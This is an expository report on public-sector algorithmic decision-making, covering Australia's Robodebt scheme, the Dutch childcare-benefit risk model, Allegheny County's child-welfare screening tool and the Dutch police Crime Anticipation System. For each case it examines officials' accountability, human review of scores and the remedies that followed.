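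DSS officials were blunter. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director, called the method "flawed" because the law required earnings to be assessed by the fortnight. In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross told DHS that the proposal was probably unlawful as well as inaccurate, and that it defeated the purpose of supporting people when they most needed help. A colleague, Murray Kimber, drafted an email describing the plan as a fundamental change to how the system assessed income, but someone toned down the wording.

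On 12 February 2015, DHS officials sent ministers a minute relaying DSS's view that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal stating that no new legislation was needed. They left out averaging and falsely wrote that the department would assess income the same way as before. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

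Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed the plan had fundamentally changed in those eleven days. Officials still proposed exactly 866,857 reviews, and their savings estimate had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while the departments were preparing the proposal.

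### How far Colleen Taylor's warning went

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer in Queensland, warned her supervisor and the help desk for compliance staff in writing that averaged figures would produce debts where none existed. She wrote that officers were having to ignore evidence that people owed nothing, and so "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act".

The DSS lawyers had judged only a proposal on paper, while Taylor could see the same fault in the files of individual cases. Her emails did not change the method, and in September 2016 DHS went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week.

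By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts, and the head of DHS, Secretary Kathryn Campbell, had sent staff a message about the online system. Taylor replied with an email that the exhibit list of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists as "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary 25 Jan 2017". According to Macdonald, Taylor feared that others were misleading Campbell, and told her there had been "a very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts. At the time, ministers were telling the public that nothing had changed.

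In about a year, the warning had gone from a frontline officer to her supervisor, to a help desk and then to the department's most senior official, but no further. DHS kept averaging incomes, and Taylor retired in mid-2017, as The Canberra Times reported. An inquiry into public servants' conduct later found that Campbell had committed 12 breaches, including a failure to respond sufficiently to whistleblower complaints, according to The New Daily (2024).

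Taylor recognised a problem she could not solve and referred it upwards, as workers do in Garicano's model. The model assumes that someone above the worker will then try to solve it.

### What the Ombudsman and the tribunal found out

The Ombudsman's office began investigating on 10 January 2017 and asked DHS for its legal advice, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Six days later, the office's representatives met Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS. Two years earlier, Wilson had emailed her concerns about averaging, but the Royal Commission found that she did not tell the representatives about the 2014 legal advice.

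DSS had meanwhile obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote, without citing a statute or case, that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort". According to DHS's figures, it had used averaging on three-quarters of the people in the online version of the scheme, so the phrase described the scheme poorly.

When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion and said that DHS had since changed the process so that people could correct the figures. This was untrue, because DHS had always planned to let people correct them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

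Even so, the Ombudsman now had two contradictory opinions and a weak explanation of why they differed. He decided not to raise the question of legality in his April 2017 report. After examining the business rules, he concluded that they accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited this conclusion against critics for the next two years. In 2018 his office again questioned the legality of averaging, but DHS persuaded it not to mention the issue in its 2019 report.

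Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews benefit decisions, had the legal understanding that was missing from the Ombudsman's report. They set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned. DHS disagreed but did not refer these decisions to DSS for a possible appeal, which might have settled the point. It followed the tribunal's directions in each case but continued to average other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so few outsiders could see the pattern.

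In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and DSS never had the advice finalised. The next year Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. DHS used other evidence to recalculate it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But it consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September 2019 that an average alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

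### Who could have stopped it

| Who | What they knew or had been told | By when | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSS lawyers and policy staff | Averaging did not fit the law | Late 2014 | Their advice to colleagues |
| Senior DHS officials | DSS thought the law had to change | Early 2015 | The proposal and the way DHS ran the scheme |
| Ministers | A minute had told them the same | February 2015 | The whole scheme |
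| Compliance officers | Averaging created false debts | Early 2016 | Nothing in the method |
| Ombudsman's office | DSS held contradictory legal opinions | Early 2017 | What it published |
| Tribunal members | An average could not prove a debt | Mid-2018 at the latest | One debt at a time |

Tribunal members understood the fault and had the legal power to act on it, but only in the cases before them. When a member cancelled a debt because the method was unlawful, the method still applied to hundreds of thousands of other people. The Secretary and the ministers could have ended the method's use at any time. They needed very little technical knowledge to decide whether to, because understanding the fault takes only simple arithmetic, such as dividing 13,000 by 26.

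Better training for caseworkers or a more readable program would therefore have made little difference. Of Burrell's three sources of opacity, secrecy mattered most here, and the most important secret was a legal opinion. The people charged with the supposed debts knew less than anyone in the table, because their notices did not explain the calculation.

### Why it lasted more than four years

Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. The cabinet proposal and the explanation to the Ombudsman support her account, and the two corruption findings confirm part of it. Concealment probably got the scheme through cabinet and past the Ombudsman, but it does not explain why DHS disregarded the tribunal, whose members had told the department plainly what was wrong.

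The projected savings explain more of that. Whitecross told the Royal Commission that Withnell had seemed "particularly unhappy" in 2015 that a projected saving of A$1.2 billion might be at risk, as reported in The New Daily's *Department ‘anger’ over robodebt scheme* (2022). To make averaging lawful, the government would have had to ask parliament to retrospectively change the rules for benefits people had received years before. Without averaging, DHS would have had to pay officers to check files by hand, and the savings depended on avoiding that. Campbell said ministers had not pressured her over the change to the brief, according to The New Daily (2023). That may be true, but officials who already know that a minister wants savings can act on that knowledge without further pressure.

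Staff who objected had few ways to force a response. Some told Holmes they had felt silenced, and some left the public service. DHS had also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, which weakened the most obvious outside source of warnings. At a hearing, Holmes told a former DHS general counsel that the response to questions about legality had been to "hunker down and wait to be sued", according to InDaily's *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink* (2023).

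Some senior people said they had not known. Campbell said she "did not notice" that officials had made a major change to the brief. Karen Harfield, a general manager at DHS, said she learned around September 2016 that staff were applying averaging to more people than intended (The New Daily, 2022). Catherine Halbert, a senior DSS official, said people in her department were angry when they discovered that DHS had built something different from what they expected. Morrison said he had not known about the departments' discussions of legality.

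These accounts are more believable for 2015 and 2016 than for later years. A minister who read in February 2015 that the law had to change, and in March that it didn't, could have assumed that officials had solved the problem, though he could also have asked how. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Campbell, Halbert, Morrison and the former DHS chief counsel Annette Musolino had not engaged in corrupt conduct, but this finding does not establish how much each of them knew.

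After January 2017, senior officials and ministers had little excuse for not knowing about the error. By then the press had explained the problem, and the national body for community services had written to the human services minister to say that averaging was inaccurate. In July 2017 a DHS lawyer also sent Campbell a summary of a barrister's conference paper that called the method unlawful. According to the Goulburn Post, the Royal Commission found that Christian Porter, then social services minister, should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it had.

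### Repayments and findings against officials

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of roughly A$1,960 each. Holmes also put the debts the government wrote off at A$1.751 billion. That is close to the A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people that Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, counted for the whole scheme, so it probably includes debts that people had already repaid. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* put the amount recovered at A$1.76 billion, apparently confusing the debts raised with the money collected. The article also reported that the inquiry had found the scheme caused at least three known suicides.

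A class action in 2020 brought A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. The claimants reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, or up to A$548 million with legal and administrative costs. The court approved the settlement in June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), which put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

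The compensation payments still required legal and legislative work in late 2026. In August, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company financing the lawsuit had appealed over its share. The government also planned a law to exempt compensation for about 125,000 people from tax and benefit income tests, according to *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News). Without the exemption, compensation for a wrongly calculated debt could reduce someone's current benefit.

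Action against individual officials took longer and led to less. In 2024, the inquiry into public servants' conduct found that Campbell, her successor Renée Leon and ten unnamed officials had breached the code of conduct, SBS reported. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it, because it did not expect to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. It began an investigation in April 2025 and published the findings against Withnell and Wilson in March 2026.

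The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors. Some of the key admissions were answers it had compelled in its own investigation. Such answers can help an inquiry establish what happened, but a criminal court could not have admitted these as evidence. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised the commission for holding its hearings in private, saying this put officials' reputations ahead of the benefits of exposing corruption in public.

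### Which recommendations the government carried out

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57 recommendations. The government agreed to 56, some only in principle, according to The New Daily (2023).

The recommendations addressing the events of March 2015 have fared best. Holmes recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needed a change in the law, and that officials attach any legal advice on this when they circulated the proposal to other agencies or cabinet ministers. She also recommended that the law require public servants to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that the government had implemented her recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman.

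Progress on automated decisions has been much slower. Holmes recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the safeguards that the Ombudsman later found missing in aged care. She also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated systems for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use. But she asked the government only to "consider" the framework and the body, so it could accept both recommendations without committing to either.

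In November 2026 the Attorney-General's Department was still developing the framework and had given no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). An independent research centre was still calling for an oversight body. By then the aged-care algorithm had been setting funding levels for a year.

Two recommendations dealt with staff such as Taylor. Services Australia, which replaced DHS, was to consult frontline workers when designing new programs, and managers were to have "constructive processes" for reviewing and responding to their feedback. Both are sensible, but Taylor already had a supervisor, a help desk and the Secretary's email address, and she needed someone with authority to be required to answer her.

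After the Clayton Utz episode, Holmes recommended that DSS and Services Australia either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. She set no such deadline for answering a caseworker's warning. If DHS had been required to answer Taylor in writing within three months of her first emails, it would have had to explain well before the September 2016 launch why officers should ignore evidence that people owed nothing.

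## Reviewing a risk score without reasons in the Netherlands and Allegheny County

Colleen Taylor could tell that Robodebt was creating false debts because its method was simple arithmetic and the evidence was in her files. Officials usually can't check a learned model's results that way. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used such a model to pick out childcare-benefit applications that might contain errors, and officials examined them without knowing why the model had picked them. From 2016 hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, saw a risk score for families reported for suspected child abuse or neglect. The county told them little about how its model produced the score.

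The Dutch model treated foreign parents as riskier for at least two and a half years. Researchers found that workers in Allegheny County corrected some of their model's mistakes.

### How the Dutch model chose 100 applications

Childcare benefit, which is separate from the child benefit described in the opening section, covers part of what parents spend on registered daycare. About 583,000 households received it in 2020. The tax authority pays in advance, usually before anyone has checked the parents' figures, and recovers any excess later. The benefit covers up to 96% of a poor family's costs, so a mistake can leave the family with a very large debt. The director of the tax authority's benefits office said the model was meant to catch errors before the money went out.

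The fullest account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published in July 2020. The benefits office trained the model on past applications known to be correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the daycare centre. The model added up the points and gave each application a score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher it scored.

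One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, the two possible answers were worth 8 points and −1 point. The director said that not being Dutch raised the estimated risk but could not produce a high score on its own.

Every month the software drafted decisions and turned most of them into formal awards without human involvement. Before the awards were made, the model ranked the applications, and the 100 with the highest scores went to officials. The benefits office gave the regulator a slightly different account, saying that officials in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8 and then took the next highest. Both accounts can be right if fewer than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8.

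An official who received one of these applications could check the data, call the parent or ask for documents. The parent might wait for the payment during this review. If the official was satisfied, she released the application and the office paid any overdue amount.

The official could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax authority told the regulator that the official "does not know why the system selects a case". She therefore had operating knowledge but not case-level understanding. If a mother phoned to ask what was wrong with her application, the official would not know whether the model had reacted to the daycare centre's distance, the mother's nationality or something else, so she could only ask for more documents.

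Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) called the model a black box. It was one to the official, but a scorecard is one of the easiest kinds of learned model to read. The office could have shown her the five indicators that added most to each score. In Burrell's terms, her ignorance came from withheld information, not from the model's complexity. The office's technical staff could read the scorecards, but even they had no records of how they had trained the model before March 2016.

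### What the regulator and Amnesty found

The regulator began investigating after a tip in April 2017. That July the tax authority wrote in a letter that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director conceded that this was not entirely complete, and that a statement about dual nationality in the same letter was incorrect. Anyone who opened the scorecard in use in July 2017 could have seen the nationality indicator. The people who drafted the letter either had not asked the technical staff or had left out their answer.

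The office had already dropped the indicator by the time of the correction. When it retrained the model in a routine update in 2018, nationality no longer helped to predict errors, so the office left it out of the October scorecard. The office explained that better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of incorrect applications. It did not claim to have removed the indicator because it was discriminatory, and it might well have kept the indicator if nationality had still predicted errors.

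Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using the nationality indicator had been unlawful and discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the regulator could not confirm this because the training records were missing. Nationality had some relevance, since a foreign parent needs lawful residence to qualify, but the model did not check residence. The regulator suggested an indicator that would have tested a legal requirement by recording whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU national registered with a Dutch municipality, or another foreigner with a valid permit.

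Amnesty International went further in October 2021 and called the practice racial profiling. The regulator had found too little evidence of racial discrimination because it could not establish that the office intended to separate people by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that effect. Amnesty argued that nationality is part of ethnicity, and that scoring people on it reflected an assumption that foreigners were more likely to commit fraud. The Dutch government replied that asking whether someone was a citizen did not make nationality a risk factor. That defence is poor because the answer changed the score. It is harder to settle whether the discrimination was also racial, since that depends partly on how closely the law ties nationality to ethnicity.

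Officials could not have prevented the discrimination by judging each file correctly, because the regulator counted the greater chance of a manual check as a disadvantage in itself. Suppose 10% of applicants are foreign but they make up 25 of the 100 highest scores. Foreign parents are then three times as likely as Dutch parents to face a check and wait for their money, even if officials decide all 100 cases correctly. An official might notice many foreign names among her files, but she would need system-level understanding, in the form of figures for all the applications she never saw, to know that there were too many.

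### How much of the scandal came from the model

The childcare-benefits scandal went far beyond the model. From 2011 the government took an increasingly harsh approach to suspected fraud. According to Amnesty International, a family could lose every euro it had received because of a missing signature on a daycare contract or a late payment of the parents' own contribution. Parents labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 were automatically treated as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and lost the right to repay in instalments. Some lost their homes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and by June of that year 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

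At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent officials roughly 9,000 applications between the start of 2013 and the middle of 2020. Officials presumably cleared some of them, and some families may have appeared more than once. So unless the monthly number was far higher in earlier years, the model cannot have selected most of the 42,000. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

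Staff also searched for fraud by nationality without the model, so switching it off would not have prevented those searches. In one case, after an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the office examined all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The office found no link between nationality and abuse, and considered a shared location the more likely explanation. According to the regulator, the team that investigated organised fraud did not use the model to choose its cases, though it sometimes looked up applicants' scores to add to an existing suspicion.

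The model mattered most when combined with these harsh rules. The official who opened the file could label the parent a fraudster over a small error, and the parent might never learn what had drawn attention to her. In a more forgiving system, a request for a missing document would have been only a nuisance.

The regulator's 2020 report described the model as still in use, and Amnesty wrote about it in the present tense in 2021, but neither is good evidence of whether it is in use in 2026.

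### What an Allegheny screener sees

Allegheny County began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When a teacher, neighbour or relative calls the county's hotline, a call screener records the allegations and looks up what the county already knows about the family. She then runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20 estimating how likely the county is to remove a child from the home within two years. The tool calculates the score from county records, such as earlier child-welfare reports, time in jail and use of public services, and does not use what the caller has just said.

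The screener recommends whether the county should investigate. For most scores, screeners use their own judgement, but for the highest scores an investigation is the default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the call.

Suppose a teacher reports that a boy has come to school twice without a coat. His parents were investigated several times when his older brother was small, and his father has been in jail. The tool might return a score of 18. The screener knows the complaint is minor and the teacher has no other concerns, but she would have to persuade her supervisor to close it. On another call, a nurse describes an unexplained bruise on a baby whose parents have no county records. The tool might return a 4, and the screener would be right to give the score very little weight.

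The screeners knew roughly what kind of records the model used, but the county did not tell them which items counted or how much. The reason given was that workers might game the tool by recording information selectively to get the score they wanted. That concern is reasonable where workers enter the deciding answers themselves, as the Australian aged-care assessors do. But an Allegheny screener cannot change a father's jail record, and most of the information behind the score was in the county's databases before the call. Secrecy therefore had less benefit in Allegheny, with much the same drawbacks.

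A screener might also have wanted to question some of the design choices. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, cite research by Gerchick and colleagues, who found that the designers had combined risk scores at the household level, so one person's history can make a whole family look "risky by association". Gerchick and colleagues argued that such choices act as policy but escape democratic oversight. The software company in Arkansas had made a similar choice when it picked a formula that left out diabetes.

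### Did the screeners notice wrong scores?

For a time, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even where disagreeing required a supervisor's approval.

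If two calls both showed a risk score of 19, but the second should have shown 11, a screener who relied only on the score would treat them alike. The Allegheny screeners tended to treat such calls differently, because they also had evidence about the second family from the call and the family's file. They could do this without knowing that the software had a fault.

The study has limits. It counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the correct inputs, whether or not the score matched the child's real danger. The researchers also observed ordinary work in one county and did not assign errors at random. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so the screeners were not simply ignoring it. They used the score but departed from it more often when it was wrong, which is better than many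 subjects manage in laboratory experiments on automation bias.

Two years later, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of screening decisions and interviewed the workers. With the workers' decisions, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated was 9 percentage points. The researchers estimated that it would have been 20 if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. Saxena and Guha find this ironic, because the county had introduced the tool partly to correct the screeners' own biases.

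The smaller gap does not prove that the workers made better decisions in every respect or that the right families were investigated. The researchers' results were more mixed on accuracy than on disparity. The 20-point gap is also hypothetical, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone, and a different cut-off for investigation could have produced a different gap. A gap of 9 points remained after the workers made their decisions.

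### Guessing how the score works

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed Allegheny workers and watched them use the tool. The workers had received so little information about it that they made a game of learning how it behaved. They would guess the score before running the tool, then compare their guesses with the result and discuss what might explain the difference.

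This is a clever way to learn about a model whose rules nobody will explain. After a few hundred calls, a screener might correctly expect a large family with a long record to score highly, so a 6 for such a family would surprise her and she would look again. But the game taught her to predict the score, not to judge whether it was right. If the model gave too much weight to old reports, she would learn to expect that error. She might also settle on a wrong theory of the model and apply it for years, since nobody with access to the model would correct her.

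Some of the scores never made sense to the workers, who came to regard the tool as unreliable. This was partly because the screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the model estimated the chance of a removal within two years. The boy without a coat could be at low risk now but have a high risk of later removal. A one-page explanation of what the score predicted, with some examples, would have helped with this without letting anyone game the score.

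Kawakami and colleagues also found that workers felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool. So although screeners could still disagree with it, doing so had some downside for them.

More recent evidence makes their willingness to disagree look less impressive. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of discussions among child-welfare caseworkers, who ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When a score conflicted with their own decision, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their minds.

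Those complaints about the algorithm may well be justified. But workers who give the same explanation whenever they disagree with a score will dismiss good scores as well as bad ones, and will be right only when the software is wrong. The Allegheny screeners did better than this in the study of the software fault, since they could distinguish right scores from wrong ones to some extent. It is harder to determine how often they rejected a score that would have protected a child, because the county does not investigate the calls they close.

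It is unclear whether Allegheny still uses the tool in late 2026. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a campaigning article from July, described a Pittsburgh-area tool as under an open federal disability-discrimination inquiry that had begun in 2022 and had produced no public findings. This is weak evidence that the tool had not been dropped. The article also reported that the federal government was offering child-welfare agencies up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 to try out predictive analytics, including during hotline calls.

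Saxena and Guha cite a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, which found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it. They also note that Illinois and Los Angeles County had shut down their programs, and that Oregon did the same in June 2022.

### Tools that caseworkers did not see as algorithms

The Allegheny screeners at least knew there was a model, even if they had to guess about it. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied a child-welfare agency in the Midwest for *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*. They spent eight months there, attended 55 meetings, conducted 20 interviews and found four algorithms in daily use. The agency served about 900 families and 1,300 children, and it used the algorithms in decisions about matters such as trauma care, the stability of foster placements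 and the risk of sex trafficking. Saxena (2023), in *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector*, places the agency in Milwaukee, Wisconsin.

Caseworkers there often did not recognise a tool as an algorithm, which is easy to understand if the tool looks like a form. A caseworker answers questions about a child, the answers produce a total, and the total influences what happens next. She sees this as paperwork, but it fits the researchers' broad definition of an algorithm as a computational system that takes in data, processes it and produces an output.

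When the total is wrong, a caseworker who thinks of the tool as a form will probably check her answers, as the Australian aged-care department told its assessors to do. She is less likely to ask who chose the weights, what data they came from, or whether anyone tested them on children like the one she is assessing. If an agency offered training on "algorithms", the staff who use them every day might also think it was meant for somebody else.

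Saxena and Guha extended the fieldwork to two years and found that caseworkers had to do additional work to repair decisions and procedures that the tools had disrupted. A simple tool that organised the caseworkers' own decisions around the effects of trauma did better, and families had better outcomes. But the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly. Both studies describe tools in use during the fieldwork, and it is not clear which of the four the agency has kept.

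### Why the results differed

Neither the Dutch officials nor the Allegheny screeners knew why a case had a high score. The screeners worked in much more favourable circumstances, so skill alone may not explain why they did better.

The biggest difference between the Allegheny County screener and the Dutch official was probably the information each had apart from the score. A screener first hears the allegation, which the model doesn't use. Her judgement and the score can therefore go wrong for different reasons, so each is a useful check on the other. The Dutch official started with an application that the model had already assessed. New evidence had to come from the parent, who did not know what the office doubted. If a mother sent her payslips when the problem was an unsigned daycare contract, her silence about the contract could look suspicious.

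The screeners could also compare high and low scores across many kinds of calls, which is why their guessing game worked. Dutch officials reviewed only the top 100 applications, so they could not learn how those differed from the thousands that the software had approved automatically.

Professional training probably helped in Allegheny, because people trained to assess danger to children have their own way of judging a case before they see the score. But the caseworkers in Wildeman's study were also professionals, and they used their expertise to explain scores away. Training also gives workers grounds to disagree with a score but not the authority to act on them, as the aged-care assessors in Australia found.

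Dutch officials and Allegheny screeners both had some authority to act against a risk score. A Dutch official could approve an application the model had flagged without knowing why it was flagged. But if she found a small error, such as a missing signature, the rules left her little room to treat it as minor and waive the penalty. An Allegheny screener could close most calls with a high or middling score if she could defend her reasons, and her supervisor could approve closing those with the highest scores.

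The time available for review explains much less. Hotline calls can be urgent, while a Dutch official could hold an application until the documents arrived. If extra time had been decisive, the Dutch reviews should have gone better. Instead, the delay hurt the parent, who may have been behind on her daycare bills by the time the official finished.

Incentives had a stronger influence. The Dutch tax authority had to show that its fraud-detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs, which Amnesty International called a perverse incentive to seize as much as possible. An official who cleared a family produced no savings. Child welfare agencies, by contrast, face public criticism both for taking children from their parents and for failing to remove children who are later harmed, according to Saxena and Guha. This may make workers defensive, but it gives them a reason to worry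 about false alarms as well as missed dangers.

The evidence for this comparison is uneven. The Allegheny researchers could count what workers did when scores were wrong and when they were correct. The Dutch findings cover who was selected but include little about how well officials judged the files they received. The officials may have cleared most innocent parents quickly, though that would not excuse how the model selected them. Finding out would require counting how many applications officials approved in the monthly batches and comparing the results for Dutch and foreign parents.

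If the screen had listed "not Dutch" among the reasons for a check, an official might have challenged it, and the tax authority could hardly have told the regulator that nationality played no part. But the official might also have accepted foreign nationality as a sensible ground for suspicion, as colleagues did when they searched for Ghanaian applicants. Such an explanation would have been most useful to someone with the authority to change the model.

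### Who took the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nominally in charge of an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, while the system's reputation stays intact. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after which public accounts focused on the operators' and pilots' mistakes.

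The Dutch officials could easily have taken the blame, since each reviewed a score she could not explain and gave a family her decision. But the formal blame fell on people above them. The whole cabinet resigned. Months later, the regulator fined the outgoing finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, €2.75 million as head of the tax authority, according to Computable, a Dutch trade publication. The fine covered the authority's wider misuse of nationality data as well as the model. In a letter to parliament that December, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for benefits, noted having already endorsed the regulator's conclusions.

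So Elish's idea of the crumple zone does not fit the Dutch case well. The term describes a person whom others put in charge of a system without giving her control over it, but the parents who suffered for the Dutch system's errors never operated it. Thompson's problem of many hands fits better, since politicians set the harsh policy, technical staff trained the model, and officials applied the penalties.

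Allegheny has the structure of a moral crumple zone, but none of the three studies describes a worker who was blamed in this way. Suppose a screener persuades her supervisor to close the call about the boy without a coat, despite a score of 18, and the boy is badly hurt a month later. An inquiry would find the score in the file and ask why she ignored it. If she had followed a score of 18 and sent an investigator to a harmless family, hardly anyone would have asked her to explain. This gives her a reason to follow high scores even when she doubts them.

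But the screener has real control over her decision, and she should answer for using it carelessly. She would be a moral crumple zone only if the inquiry blamed her for something the county had kept from her, such as how the model treated old records. To judge that fairly, the inquiry would need to know what she heard on the call, what the county had told her about the score, and what would have happened to her had she disagreed with it more often.

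The Australian aged-care assessors fit the idea more closely than either group because their department blamed their entries for wrong funding levels, which the assessors could not change.

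## Staff who translate between developers and users

The Allegheny screeners had to guess how their risk score worked because the county told them so little. The Dutch police instead placed a group of staff between the data scientists who built a model and the managers who acted on it, and asked this group to interpret the results. The model, called the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), predicted where and when burglaries, car thefts and robberies were likely. Within a few years, the go-betweens at one station had largely replaced its predictions with their own judgement without anyone else knowing.

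*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes 31 months of fieldwork at that station, from October 2016 to April 2019. According to Waardenburg's dissertation, which includes a version of the study, one researcher spent 565 hours observing the station's intelligence officers, sat in on management meetings and conducted 33 formal interviews. The fieldwork is too old to show how the police use CAS in 2026.

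### How the model scored a neighbourhood

The police built CAS themselves instead of buying PredPol, an American product, to avoid sharing sensitive data and to control which variables went in. They left out data about individuals to prevent profiling. The data scientists divided the country into small squares and gave the model three years of history for each one, at two-week intervals. Of the model's 47 predictors, 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. The other 19 described the population, such as the average house price or the number of one-parent households.

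CAS used logistic regression, a standard way of estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the probability of a particular crime in the square over the next two weeks. Each x is the value of one predictor, and each b is a weight that the software fitted to past data. Every week the software recalculated the probabilities and coloured the squares whose probability passed a threshold. The map used darker colours for higher risks but did not show why a square was red.

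### From passing on predictions to replacing them

The intelligence officers had little preparation for this work. They were back-office staff who searched police databases on behalf of colleagues on the street, and their job required no particular knowledge of technology or policing. After a trial of CAS in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the police academy suggested giving them a larger role. The officers could update predictions, for example after a burglar's arrest, add local detail and explain why a crime was likely. The data scientists agreed, but thought the officers could do this without understanding the model, and one said that "they just get the maps".

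At first the officers passed the predictions on unchanged. To compile a weekly overview, they worked through a drop-down menu 168 times and typed the results into a Word document, which could take a day or two. They left nothing out because they did not know what the managers needed and assumed that the managers knew what the predictions were based on. The managers found the lists too long to use. The officers had operating knowledge of CAS, and nobody else at the station seems to have known more about it.

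Managers and data scientists both asked for more interpretation, so the officers tried to find out how the model worked. One of them, whom the researchers call Fred, said he could suggest patrols if CAS had marked a square because many crimes had happened there. If the reason was demographic, such as wealthy residents, he would want the police to warn people to improve their locks. The data scientists sent a list of variables, but it did not show which ones had produced a given prediction.

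The officers then searched the police data themselves and found what looked like a flaw. CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. When people come home from work to find a break-in, the police report gives a range of times, such as 8:00 to 18:00, and the officers concluded that the model used only the start of the range. They suggested a different calculation, but the data scientists replied that their own was the "only scientifically proven method". When an officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, a data scientist answered that the place really was a parking area. He may have been right, but by then the officers felt that the two groups did not understand each other.

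The intelligence officers made more progress with the police. They printed out predictions, sat down with patrol officers and asked about locks, street lighting and who lived in the area. The managers told them to write as little as possible and to dare to name suspects, so the intelligence officers cut the average list of 56 locations to two, and 28 time slots to five. They added notes on the housing and on criminals active nearby, sometimes with a suspect's name and photograph.

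Burglaries at the station fell by 47% in a year, which won the station a national award. The managers were pleased and credited much of the drop to the algorithm, though Waardenburg and colleagues point out that burglaries may have fallen for other reasons, such as burglars moving into cybercrime. The managers gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings.

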